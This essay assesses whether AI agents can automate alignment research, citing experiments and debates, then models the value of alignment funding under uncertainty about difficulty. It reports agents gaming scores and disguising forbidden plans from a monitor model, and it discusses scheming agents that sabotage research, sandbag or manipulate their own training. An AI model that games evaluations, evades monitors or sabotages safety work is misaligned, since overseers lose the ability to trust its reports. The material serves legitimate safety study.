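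AI labour is also fast and plentiful. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways a weak model could train a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising a superintelligence. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best. Two human researchers spent seven days refining four published methods and closed 23% of the gap. After five more days, the agents had closed 97%. Their 800 hours of research, about 20 working weeks for one person, cost about $18,000 in total.

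Small steps are supposed to keep each problem manageable, because the methods that aligned Agent N may need only modest changes to align a slightly more capable Agent N+1. A company that instead trained a much stronger model in one go would give its research agents a much harder problem. Even a slight gain in ability could matter a lot if it let a model deceive its overseers for the first time.

Methods can also fail to carry over from one model to another. The agents' best method closed 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on programming, neither of which they had worked on. But when Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 using its commercial training systems, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method, so the result may reflect the limits of an early trial.

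### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

A larger experiment in August 2026 dealt with alignment failures directly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, assigned agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to ten failures. These included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (going along with a user's false belief) and compliance with harmful requests that users disguise. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to correct it in a small open model. Each agent repeated these steps:

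1. Read a survey of the research literature and the results that other agents had posted.
2. Choose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing how well it works.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, another copy of Opus 4.8, which rejects methods that use test data or copy a stronger model's behaviour.
4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. Get a score from a separate evaluator, post it for the other agents, and start again.

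The score measured what share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one a method closed. For example, a method that raised a model from 40% to 70% on a benchmark would have closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the combined score fell to zero if any of them showed no improvement. The evaluator also disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

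According to Anthropic, the agents improved the scores for all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. For every failure, the leading method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly still worked in longer conversations in an automated audit called Petri. But when agents had only one benchmark to improve, their gains did not carry over to new tests, so the success depended partly on people supplying several good measures.

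For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for fixing seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them in the same way. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check for damage to other abilities.

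The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could see their scores and try again, while the human researchers had one attempt and no feedback. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably helped. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is the average of six proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

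In another test, Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs in which the agents started from a human idea with 30 in which they chose their own direction, and the two sets did about equally well. But the agents in both sets read the same survey of human research and mostly refined methods they found there. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one published technique. The agents may not need a human to choose among known ideas, but the test doesn't show that they could do without human ideas altogether.

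In another trial, closer to the actual plan, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is encouraging evidence about one small step, but Sonnet 5 was trying to improve scores on that kind of audit, the audit covered only the ten failures, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

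Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Usually an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a lucky score, but in eight cases it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but Anthropic warns that future models may not. Opus 4.8 also did the checking, so it may have missed some cheating for the same reasons that the agents cheated. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that current research agents are not good enough at locating this kind of cheating.

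### Two rejected papers

The agents in the August experiment had a score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues instead gave agents open research questions, taken from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question, which is close to alignment research, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and processors for its experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results.

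They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. But they dropped promising hypotheses after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on one after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

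The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but they needed to redesign the research. They were fairly honest about their results. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. It is less clear whether the AI reviewers could recognise good research, because they saw only papers that deserved rejection.

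Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred approaches and knew that AI had written the papers. But repeating one study with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same problems. So Opus 4.8 did well in one experiment and badly in the other. The experiments differed in several ways, but the most likely explanation is that an agent can tell when to change its approach if it gets a reliable score every half hour.

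Carlsmith expects AI systems to have the most trouble with conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, because people are worst at judging it. In some research, people can judge success by whether a number goes up. In ordinary empirical science, they have to interpret their results, but further experiments can correct their interpretations. In conceptual research, they can do little more than think and argue.

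Alignment research involves all of these. The August experiment covered work with a clear score, but somebody had already decided which failures to measure and how. *Aligning Autoresearch* finds that humans still play a pivotal role when agents create new benchmarks, particularly in coming up with ideas. The final decision about whether a new kind of system is safe to deploy is partly a conceptual judgement, because nobody can test that judgement by waiting for a catastrophe.

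### How honest agents could still mislead people

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could produce a convincing safety assessment for a dangerously misaligned system, even if no agent sabotages the work. Their argument runs as follows:

1. At each generation, researchers need an accurate estimate of the risk from the next system, and the risk has to be low.
2. They can't let an advanced system loose where it could do serious harm, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply.
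3. Human judgement about such questions is systematically flawed, so agents that learn from human approval will make errors that humans don't notice.
4. Researchers then have to combine many results into one estimate, and may overlook weaknesses that the results share.
5. In most sciences, later experiments or experience expose mistakes. Here the mistake may come to light only after developers have deployed a misaligned system.

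An example with invented numbers shows how training for approval can hide errors. Suppose agents write 100 reports, of which 20 contain a serious error. Reviewers catch 15 and miss 5. The developers then train the agents on the reviewers' verdicts, and the reviewers catch only 2 errors in the next 100 reports. The agents seem much better, but the training didn't penalize the kinds of error that reviewers miss, so there may still be 5 of those. The share of serious errors that go undetected would then have risen from 25% to about 70%.

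Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for work that people can't judge reliably. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that are easier to check, and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may learn the wrong skill. Developers could also split a hard judgement into easier parts, which is a form of scalable oversight. Some parts would still be hard to judge, and existing methods don't combine uncertain, overlapping answers well.

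### Ten tests that share a flaw

Suppose a new system is dangerously misaligned, and researchers run ten tests, each of which misses the danger 30% of the time. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. If they always fail together, the chance is 30%, the same as with one test.

Real tests fall in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared flaw makes all ten tests miss the danger, and that otherwise they fail independently. If each test misses the danger 30% of the time overall, the chance that all ten miss it is about 10%, almost entirely because of the shared flaw.

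The table shows how much clean test results should change someone's belief that a system is misaligned. It assumes, again with invented numbers, that the system had a 20% chance of being misaligned before testing and that an aligned system always passes.

| How the tests are related | Chance that all ten miss the danger | Chance of misalignment after ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0006% | 0.00015% |
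| 10% chance of a shared flaw | 10% | 2.4% |
| Fully correlated | 30% | 7% |

Ninety more tests of the same kind would barely change the last two rows, but a different kind of test without the same flaw would help much more.

Flaws shared by several papers can be hard to find. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how language models take on characters. Even papers with different methods may have the same blind spot if copies of one model wrote them. A shared weakness can also appear suddenly. If a new system learned to manipulate its own training, every result that assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once.

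The risk also grows with each generation. If each new system has a 2.4% chance of being misaligned despite passing its tests, and these chances are independent, the chance of at least one such failure in ten generations is about 22%. The misaligned system would then help assess its successors.

### Whether human researchers would do better

Human researchers make these mistakes too. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible ether, although the evidence for it was poor. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but give several reasons why errors in AI research would be harder to catch:

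- Agents learn to produce work that reviewers approve of, more directly than human researchers do.
- Their mistakes may not resemble human ones. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the purpose of the test to the model it is testing.
- Copies of one model share the same training and weaknesses.
- Agents can produce more research than people have time to review carefully.
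- Eventually their arguments may be too difficult for people to follow.

The point about AI systems making unfamiliar mistakes is the least convincing. Humans may not anticipate those mistakes, but reviewers who make different mistakes can catch each other's, so a mixed team might catch more errors than humans or AI systems alone. Training AI systems to win reviewers' approval is a more serious problem, because it favours whatever errors the current reviewers miss.

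Whether AI research agents reduce the risk also depends on whether developers would deploy a system they know is misaligned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human researchers alone have a 60% chance of failing to align the next system and knowing it, a 10% chance of wrongly thinking they have succeeded, and a 30% chance of succeeding. With AI agents, these chances become 15%, 25% and 60%. If developers hold back any system they know is misaligned, the agents raise the chance that a misaligned system gets deployed from 10% to 25%. If developers would deploy it anyway, the agents lower that chance from 70% to 40%.

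### Whether AI will speed up capabilities research more

AI systems may also do more for capabilities research, the work of making models more powerful, than for alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues point out that capabilities researchers can usually train a model, measure its performance and try again. Alignment researchers have no similarly direct way to measure whether a model is aligned. A failed capabilities experiment also tends to waste only money, whereas an alignment failure could be irreversible.

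Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous AI system and the methods to align it are both five years away. If AI agents then make capabilities research ten times as fast and alignment research three times as fast, the dangerous system will arrive in 6 months and the alignment methods in 20. Alignment research would finish 14 months too late, even though it sped up and would have finished on time without the agents.

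Carlsmith thinks it very possible that capabilities research is easier to automate than alignment research, but sees some reasons for hope. Cheating and flattery by AI systems also hinder capabilities research and attempts to automate biology and other sciences, so companies have strong commercial reasons to solve these problems. Much alignment research also looks like ordinary experimental science, and researchers can inspect and alter a model far more freely than a brain. These points apply less to conceptual research, and least to systems that sabotage alignment work while doing everything else well.

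Chen and colleagues expect the difference in speed to become a problem. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because testing each one took about 30 minutes of training. Some of the harder failures may appear only when an AI system works on a task for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, even if it kept improving.

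### Failures that people would notice

Carlsmith distinguishes several ways the plan could fail. Some would be much easier to notice than others, and people can respond only to the failures they notice.

| What goes wrong | Would people notice in time? |
|---|---|
| AI systems can't do alignment research at the level of top experts | Probably, because the work would be poor |
| Developers have too few examples of good research, or don't put in the effort to train systems for it | Probably, for the same reason |
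| Systems could do good research, but people can't tell good work from bad | Often not |
| Systems scheme, and sabotage the research or hold back their best work | Only if somebody catches them |
| The research is good, but there is too little time, computing power, money or staff to do enough of it | Yes, though rivals might not wait |
| No amount of research at this level would be enough | Perhaps, after a great deal of work |

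People could see that the research in the rejected NeurIPS papers was bad, so nobody would have relied on it. As agents improve, such visible failures should become rarer, and a larger share of the remaining failures may go unnoticed.

Carlsmith takes the shortage of time and resources very seriously but has no clever answer to it. Companies would have to devote enough staff and computing power to alignment, and might have to hold back more capable systems while the research agents work. Automated research makes a long delay less necessary, but he still thinks rushing the research while capabilities grow explosively would be extremely dangerous.

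He is still fairly hopeful about the overall plan, because he thinks progress on experimental research would help with conceptual research. For example, AI agents could run many experiments in which researchers put deliberate mistakes into philosophical arguments and see whether people with AI help can find them. Such experiments are a good way to compare methods of checking arguments, but success at finding planted mistakes is only indirect evidence that a method would catch mistakes nobody has thought to plant.

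### When "AI will solve it" is a reasonable belief

It is already reasonable to expect AI systems to do much of the engineering in alignment research and to find fixes for failures that people can measure well. A funder who expects AI systems to align a superintelligence needs better evidence that people can check the most important work, that the systems can do it, that they aren't sabotaging it, and that developers will give them enough time.

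She could learn the most about checking agents' work from an experiment that Bowkis and colleagues propose. One team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team looks for them with AI help. If the second team finds nearly all the errors, including false assumptions that many papers share, her confidence should rise. If human and AI reviewers often miss the same errors, it should fall, however much research the agents produce. Better checking methods would also help people use the agents' work, which matters for what researchers should do now.

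Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers. If the agents keep getting better at engineering but experts keep rejecting their research, extra computing power probably won't be enough to make the plan work. The plan would also look weaker if methods that work on small models repeatedly fail on commercial ones, as the best method from Anthropic's April experiment did, or if the methods' effects disappear after further training.

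The agents that cheated in the August experiment were mostly trying to get higher scores. Proof that a research agent had deliberately sabotaged alignment work would be much worse, because people could no longer trust anything else the same model had produced. Even without sabotage, more attempts to mislead reviewers would be a warning, especially if models also stopped revealing these attempts in their written reasoning.

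Even excellent research agents are of little use if developers don't wait for their results. If a company uses most of its AI labour to build stronger models, or releases each new model before anyone has finished checking the last one, the funder should not count on AI to solve alignment in time.

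## Calculating what extra research is worth at a given belief about difficulty

Once a funder has formed a view of how hard alignment is and how much of the work AI systems will do, she still has to work out what extra research is worth given that view.

### One more unit of effort

Cotton-Barratt's threshold model, in which effort solves a problem completely once it passes an unknown level, lets us calculate what extra research is worth. He works through the model in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. By his rough test, you are deeply uncertain about a problem's difficulty if you would give no tenfold range more than a 30% chance of containing it.

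Someone with almost no idea how difficult alignment is should spread their credence evenly over the logarithm of difficulty. Suppose the difficulty lies between $1 billion and $100 billion. An even spread over the logarithm puts half the credence below $10 billion and half above. An even spread over dollars would put about 91% of it above $10 billion, which is a strong opinion for someone so uncertain.

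Now let z be the effort that people have already spent without success, and y the highest difficulty considered. In natural logarithms (written ln), the range still to search has length ln(y/z). One more unit of effort covers about 1/z of that length, so

chance that one more unit solves the problem = 1 / (z × ln(y/z))

This assumes that the difficulty is below y. If our credence in that is p, we multiply the result by p. Someone who thinks that any solvable problem of this kind has a difficulty below y can treat p as the credence that the problem is solvable. When a reader asked about tasks that may be impossible, Cotton-Barratt replied that the value of working on them is "exactly p times" what it would be if success were known to be possible.

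Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has spent $1 billion, y is $100 billion and p is 80%. An extra $1 million then has a 0.017% chance of solving the problem. Halving p to 40% halves that chance. Raising y a hundredfold, to $10 trillion, also halves it, because ln(10,000) is twice ln(100). So if p stays the same, a funder's hundredfold error about the worst case changes the estimated value of research by only a factor of two.

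The result doesn't depend much on the even spread. Cotton-Barratt also considers someone who has no idea even of the scale of the problem. Their credences follow a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very high difficulties. One more unit of effort then succeeds with chance α/z, where α depends on how thick the tail is, so the chance is again proportional to 1/z. But the Pareto distribution assumes that the problem is certainly solvable, so this chance must also be multiplied by p.

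### What a dollar for fusion buys

For most research, success brings a stream of benefits, and an extra dollar makes the stream start a little earlier. If the world solves nuclear fusion in a year when it spends $5 billion on the problem, one extra dollar brings the solution forward by a five-billionth of a year. Cotton-Barratt assumes that spending grows at a steady rate and that other funders don't react to the extra dollar. Faster growth would make an early solution more likely, but would also make the dollar a smaller share of later budgets. These two effects roughly cancel, which leaves

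benefit per extra dollar = p × B / (R × ln(y/z))

where B is the yearly benefit of a solution and R is the world's current yearly spending on the problem.

*Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* applies this to fusion. Cotton-Barratt found about $1.5 billion of yearly spending and raised it to $5 billion to allow for other inputs. He guessed a yearly benefit of $1,000 billion, a little over 1% of the world economy, and a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far:

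0.5 × $1,000 billion / ($5 billion × 4.6) = about $22 of benefit per dollar

He thought this was high enough to suggest that the world may be spending far too little on fusion, and to justify a more careful estimate. He also warned that the formula suits only problems that people could plausibly solve within a decade or two.

Alignment doesn't fit the formula well, for a different reason. Fusion power would still be useful if it came ten years late, but a method for aligning superintelligence might be useless if it came a year after somebody built a misaligned one. In that case, total effort has to pass the threshold before a deadline.

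Let E be the total effort that people and AI systems will have supplied by that deadline without the funder's help. Her money is decisive only if the difficulty lies just above E. With an even spread, one more unit of effort has a p/(E × ln(y/z)) chance of being decisive. If E is $10 billion in the earlier example, her $1 million has only a 0.0017% chance, a tenth of the earlier figure. Adding a little more of the same work is therefore worth less if others are expected to put a lot of money or AI labour into alignment soon.

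### Why optimism and pessimism both lower the value

An even spread has sharp edges, so it is a poor guide to what happens as somebody becomes more optimistic or pessimistic. Cotton-Barratt ends his essay on cost-effectiveness by asking what would change if difficulty followed a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. For a problem with a deadline, the answer is fairly simple:

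chance of success = Φ((log E − m) / s)

Logarithms are base 10, m is the logarithm of the median difficulty, and s is the spread (standard deviation) in orders of magnitude. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

A spread of 1.5 means about a two-in-three chance that the true difficulty is within a factor of 30 of the median. With that spread, if the median equals the expected effort, the chance of success is Φ(0), or 50%. Doubling the effort adds 0.3 to log E, which raises the chance to Φ(0.2), or 58%. If the median is a thousand times higher than the expected effort, doubling the effort raises the chance from 2.3% to 3.6%, and if it is a thousand times lower, from 97.7% to 98.6%.

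The table shows how many percentage points a doubling adds for this spread and for a spread of 0.5. A spread of 0.5 means the same two-in-three chance of being within a factor of about 3.

| Median difficulty compared with expected effort | Spread of 1.5 | Spread of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times higher | 1.3 | practically 0 |
| 100 times higher | 3.7 | 0.03 |
| 10 times higher | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Equal | 8.0 | 22.6 |
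| 10 times lower | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| 100 times lower | 2.9 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 times lower | 0.9 | practically 0 |

These numbers illustrate how the model behaves. Nobody has measured the spread for alignment, and a bell curve is only a convenient shape.

With the wider spread, moving the median a thousandfold in either direction makes research six to nine times less valuable, a big reduction that the value of a solution could easily outweigh. With the narrower spread, the same move removes almost all the value. Confidence therefore lowers the priority of alignment research more than optimism or pessimism does. Strong optimists and strong pessimists should still see some point in the research if they are unsure of their estimates, but almost none if they are very sure.

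The exception is confidence that the difficulty is close to the effort the world will make. Somebody with this confidence should value extra research even more than somebody who has no idea how hard alignment is, as the 22.6 in the middle row shows. But justifying a spread as narrow as 0.5 would take unusually good evidence. Somebody with that spread and a median of $10 billion puts a 68% chance on the difficulty lying between about $3 billion and $32 billion, which badly fails Cotton-Barratt's 30% test for deep uncertainty. A spread of 1.5 passes because it puts at most a 26% chance on any tenfold range.

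The zeros in the table are also sensitive to small doubts about the spread. Suppose someone thinks that alignment is a thousand times too hard, with a spread of 0.5, but gives a 5% chance that the spread should be 1.5. Doubling the effort then adds 5% of 1.3 points, or about 0.07 points. That gain is small, but it is about 20,000 times what they would expect if they were certain of the narrow spread, so almost all the value they should place on research comes from the chance that the spread is wider.

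Few funders can double a whole field's effort. With a spread of 1.5, a 1% increase adds about 0.11 points if the median equals the expected effort, and about 0.016 points if the median is a thousand times higher or lower. If the same money could reduce the risk by the equivalent of 0.05 points in some other way (an invented figure), alignment research would be the better choice unless the funder's median was more than about 90 times higher or lower than the expected effort. She would therefore make the same decision whether her median was ten times the expected effort or a tenth of it.

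### Two humps

Using a bell curve also assumes that credence falls steadily on both sides of one central estimate. Cotton-Barratt expects a single peak unless people have distinct ideas of how to solve the problem. They do in alignment, where today's methods might be enough or a solution might need a theory that nobody has begun to write.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment requires about a thousandth of the expected effort and a 50% chance that it requires about a thousand times that effort, with a narrow spread around each value. They are very uncertain about the difficulty and think there is an even chance that alignment will be solved. But doubling the effort would barely change that chance, because the expected effort is already more than enough if alignment is easy, and twice as much would still be far too little if it is hard.

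The value of extra research depends on how much credence a funder puts on alignment being slightly harder than the world will otherwise manage, so her uncertainty alone doesn't show that research is valuable. She probably puts a fair amount of credence there if she is uncertain because she can imagine difficulties across the whole range, but she may put almost none there if she is torn between two confident theories.

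### When more confidence in a solution means less reason to work

The effect of "alignment is solvable" on priority depends on which claim somebody means. Let q be the credence that alignment is possible at all, d the chance that it gets solved by default if it is possible, and h the chance that the extra research would rescue a case that is possible but not solved by default. Then

increase in the chance of success = q × (1 − d) × h

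Suppose, with invented numbers, that q is 80%, d is 50% and h is 1%. The research then adds 0.4 percentage points. If a new argument raises q to 96%, the research adds 0.48 points. Both figures rise by a fifth, because the research's value is proportional to credence in "possible at all". If the funder instead keeps q at 80% and raises d to 75%, the research adds only 0.2 points. Priority falls as credence in "solved by default" rises, because fewer cases are left to rescue.

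These results hold only if the other quantities stay fixed, and often they don't. Someone who decides that alignment is easier than they thought will usually raise both d and h. In the log-normal example, the pessimist whose median for the required effort is a thousand times the expected effort sees a 2.3% chance of success by default, and doubling the effort rescues about 1.4% of the remaining cases. If that median falls to the expected effort, the chance of success by default rises to 50%, but doubling the effort now rescues 16% of the remaining cases. Extra research becomes about six times as valuable, even though it is needed less often.

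Evidence that alignment is easier than expected should therefore make a deep pessimist more willing to fund alignment research and an optimist less willing, even when both understand the evidence correctly.

### Partial progress

In the threshold model, progress that falls short of a full solution has no value, but alignment research also produces things that are useful on their own, such as a test that catches one kind of deception.

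Suppose half the benefit of alignment research comes from crossing a threshold and half from gradual improvements, and each doubling of effort secures another 5% of the gradual half. With these invented numbers, a doubling is worth at least 2.5% of the total benefit, even to someone certain that the threshold is out of reach. Counting partial progress strengthens the case for research mostly for people who think alignment is very easy or very hard, because the threshold model gives values near zero at both extremes. But partial progress can also do harm if it makes a dangerous system look safe enough to deploy.

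If alignment is a collection of many problems, each doubling of effort may solve roughly the same number of them. Cotton-Barratt argues for this "law of logarithmic returns" on the assumption that a field's problems vary widely in difficulty and that the harder ones aren't systematically more valuable. If ten problems cost $1 million each, ten cost $2 million, ten cost $4 million, and so on, then solving the first ten costs $10 million in total, the first twenty $30 million and the first thirty $70 million. Each further set of ten requires a little more than doubling total spending.

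Researchers usually can't tackle problems in order of difficulty, but returns are still close to logarithmic when they work on all the problems at once. In one of Cotton-Barratt's simulations, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. As total effort rises from 200 to 1,000 units, the return on another unit falls to about a quarter of its earlier value, compared with a fifth if returns were exactly logarithmic. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) finds support for the pattern in data on drug approvals, how production costs fall with experience, and historical progress in research.

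The argument doesn't apply to fields where one discovery matters far more than all the others. Alignment may well be such a field, if a way to supervise systems smarter than people is worth more than all the smaller results combined. Past data on drugs can't show whether it is. A funder who believes it is should use the threshold model for the central discovery and logarithmic returns for the rest.

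Logarithmic returns are also only a starting point for when we know little about a problem's structure. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, yet going from $1 million to $2 million would not have helped much, because the money had to pay for doses for billions of people. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have helped much more. Alignment could have a similar fixed cost. If testing any serious method takes a certain number of very expensive training runs, doubling a budget that can't pay for even one run does little.

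### Whether alignment could be a thousand times less tractable

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* responds to some people's view that misaligned AI is an enormous problem but deserves low priority because it seems so intractable. It argues that calling the problem that intractable is a much stronger claim than it sounds. The paper defines tractability as the share of a problem that doubling resources would be expected to solve, and takes 10% as a baseline.

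If doubling the resources spent on a problem gives a 10% chance of solving it, a problem ten times more tractable would be completely solved by one doubling. Such problems are rarely also large and neglected. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for a 10% chance of success. The essay's author thinks humanity could do much better than that with a thousand times the resources, even on a Mars colony or the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Most problems should therefore lie between 1% and 100% per doubling, a hundredfold range. Differences in scale can be greater. In the essay's example, many alignment researchers put the existential risk from advanced AI at around 30%, about 300 times Toby Ord's rough estimate for nuclear war over the next century.

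This argument partly assumes its conclusion, since it starts from logarithmic returns, which come from being very uncertain about difficulty. In the log-normal table, the claim roughly holds with a spread of 1.5, where a doubling adds between 0.9 and 8 points across a millionfold range of median difficulty, but it fails completely with a spread of 0.5. The hundredfold range is therefore a good reply to somebody who calls alignment intractable on a hunch, but not to somebody with a specific argument that it is far out of reach.

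The essay allows for such arguments, since a problem can fall outside the range if it is unsolvable in theory or if nobody has a plan for solving it. The essay quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel or teleportation because they had no way to approach them. In the comments, a reader points out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had said it saw no promising angle of attack on the core of alignment. If MIRI is right, alignment may be an exception.

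Another reader objects that neglected problems are often neglected because they are hard to work on. When this reader looked into helping people adapt to extreme heat, they couldn't find any organisation to fund. The objection is weaker for alignment, where many teams could use more money or staff. But it may still apply to the most neglected parts of the field, where funders would also hope to find the best opportunities.

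### Acting for one world while living in another

A funder who isn't sure how hard alignment is can judge a grant by how much it would help at each level of difficulty, weighted by the probability of that level. This example uses the earlier credences of 30% that alignment is easy, 50% that it is hard and 20% that trial and error can't solve it. These and the other figures are invented.

| | Credence | Points the grant adds if this is true | Product |
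|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Hard | 50% | 0.2 | 0.100 |
| Out of reach | 20% | 0.02 | 0.004 |

The grant adds 0.107 points, 93% of which comes from the case where alignment is hard, so the funder can mostly ignore the other two cases when planning it. She should make a change that slightly improves the project in the hard case even if it makes the project useless in the easy one.

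Because she plans every day for the case where alignment is hard but solvable, she may start to believe that it is the true one. Suppose she is offered a second grant that would add 1 point if alignment is out of reach and nothing otherwise. At her original credence of 20%, this grant is worth 0.2 points, nearly twice as much as the first. But if she now treats each case's share of the first grant's value as the probability of that case, she will put the chance that alignment is out of reach at only 4%, value the second grant at 0.04 points, and turn it down.

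Yudkowsky has warned against this kind of mistake. A commenter on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to him, summarises his view as being that people facing terrible odds assume they are in a world where their plan might work, and after doing this a couple of times they are living in a fantasy. The commenter recalls him saying that people can do this about once before it becomes a bad idea. The odds do shrink quickly as assumptions accumulate. If a plan depends on five convenient assumptions, each with an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all five hold is only about 3%.

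The reply accepts the warning but argues that the phrase "dying with dignity", which Yudkowsky uses for improving humanity's odds while expecting to lose, will discourage people from looking for good plans. It recommends a habit from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A losing player works out which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and plays as if one of them will come, while remembering that it probably won't. The reply also defends working on one necessary part of a plan even if the other parts will probably fail. This is sound as long as the funder multiplies the value of that work by the chance that the other parts succeed.

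Several commenters object that a card player knows every card in the deck, whereas nobody knows all the ways AI could turn out well. Someone who stakes everything on the only way out they can see may destroy others they can't see. For example, a reckless campaign to stop one company might ruin the trust that a later agreement would need. This is a good reason to count the damage in cases where the plan fails. The table can include this damage, since the points a grant adds can be negative.

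Yudkowsky also suggests measuring progress by the logarithm of the odds of survival. By this measure, going from a 1% to a 2% chance of survival is about as good as going from 50% to 67%, because both roughly double the odds. One commenter defends the measure because people can often tell which of two plans is better even when both seem to leave the chance of survival at roughly zero. It may be useful for such comparisons, but a funder comparing alignment with other causes should use ordinary probabilities, since the first change adds one percentage point to the chance of survival and the second adds 17.

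### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Even a good grant may have only a tiny chance of making the difference, such as the 0.0017% in the earlier example. The case for it then rests on multiplying that tiny chance by a very large benefit. Many people distrust such arguments because of a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. You don't believe him, but if you decide by multiplying probabilities by benefits, he can always promise enough to make handing over the wallet seem worthwhile.

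Comparing alignment research to Pascal's mugging is unfair if the individual chance of making a difference is small only because many people share the work. Suppose a thousand teams together raise the chance of solving alignment by 2 percentage points. Each team adds 0.002 points on average, just as each nurse in a vaccination campaign prevents a small part of an epidemic, but neither effort as a whole is like Pascal's mugging.

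Experts also expect efforts to reduce AI risks to have more than a tiny effect overall. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, asked about a scenario in which organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The experts' estimated chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI misalignment was 8 percentage points lower in this scenario, at 9%. This difference is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it reflects all kinds of mitigation, so alignment research accounts for only an unknown part of it.

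The case also doesn't need an astronomical benefit. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who cares about people's consumption over time and discounts the future by 3% a year. Even if existential risk is only roughly 1%, in line with the estimates of the prominent sceptic Yann LeCun, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. However, the planner is giving up consumption to eliminate the risk entirely, and there is a lot to lose because advanced AI in the model also raises economic growth to 30% a year. A research grant would change the chance of safety only slightly. The paper's conclusion that the world hugely underinvests in alignment research therefore also depends on more research lowering the risk by enough to justify its cost.

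The objection is much stronger against a confident pessimist who funds alignment anyway. If the median difficulty is a thousand times too high and the spread is 0.5, doubling the whole field's effort raises the chance of solving alignment by about 3 in 100 million. For the 8 billion people alive today, that is equivalent to saving about 260 lives, which is a poor return on doubling a large field. If a solution would also make possible 10 million billion future lives (an invented figure), the same calculation gives more than 300 million lives, so the decision then depends almost entirely on a guess about the distant future.

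Some philosophers accept this result because the alternatives also have problems. If we ignored every probability below one in a million, for example, we would pay a great deal for a benefit with a chance just above that line and nothing for a benefit a billion times greater with a chance just below it. We could also make almost any precaution look worthless by dividing it into small enough parts. Other philosophers answer that any theory on which we should hand over the wallet must be wrong, even if nobody can say exactly what is wrong with it.

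A funder doesn't have to settle that dispute, because she has no good reason to trust a figure like 3 in 100 million. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that doubling the field's effort would cause a catastrophe, for example by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner, the expected harm is about 30 times larger than the expected benefit. If there is a 5% chance that she is overconfident about the difficulty, the expected benefit is about 20,000 times larger than she thought. Both corrections are guesses, but they matter far more than the original figure. When the calculated chance is that small, she would do better to examine her confidence in the model than to multiply the result by a larger estimate of the future's value.

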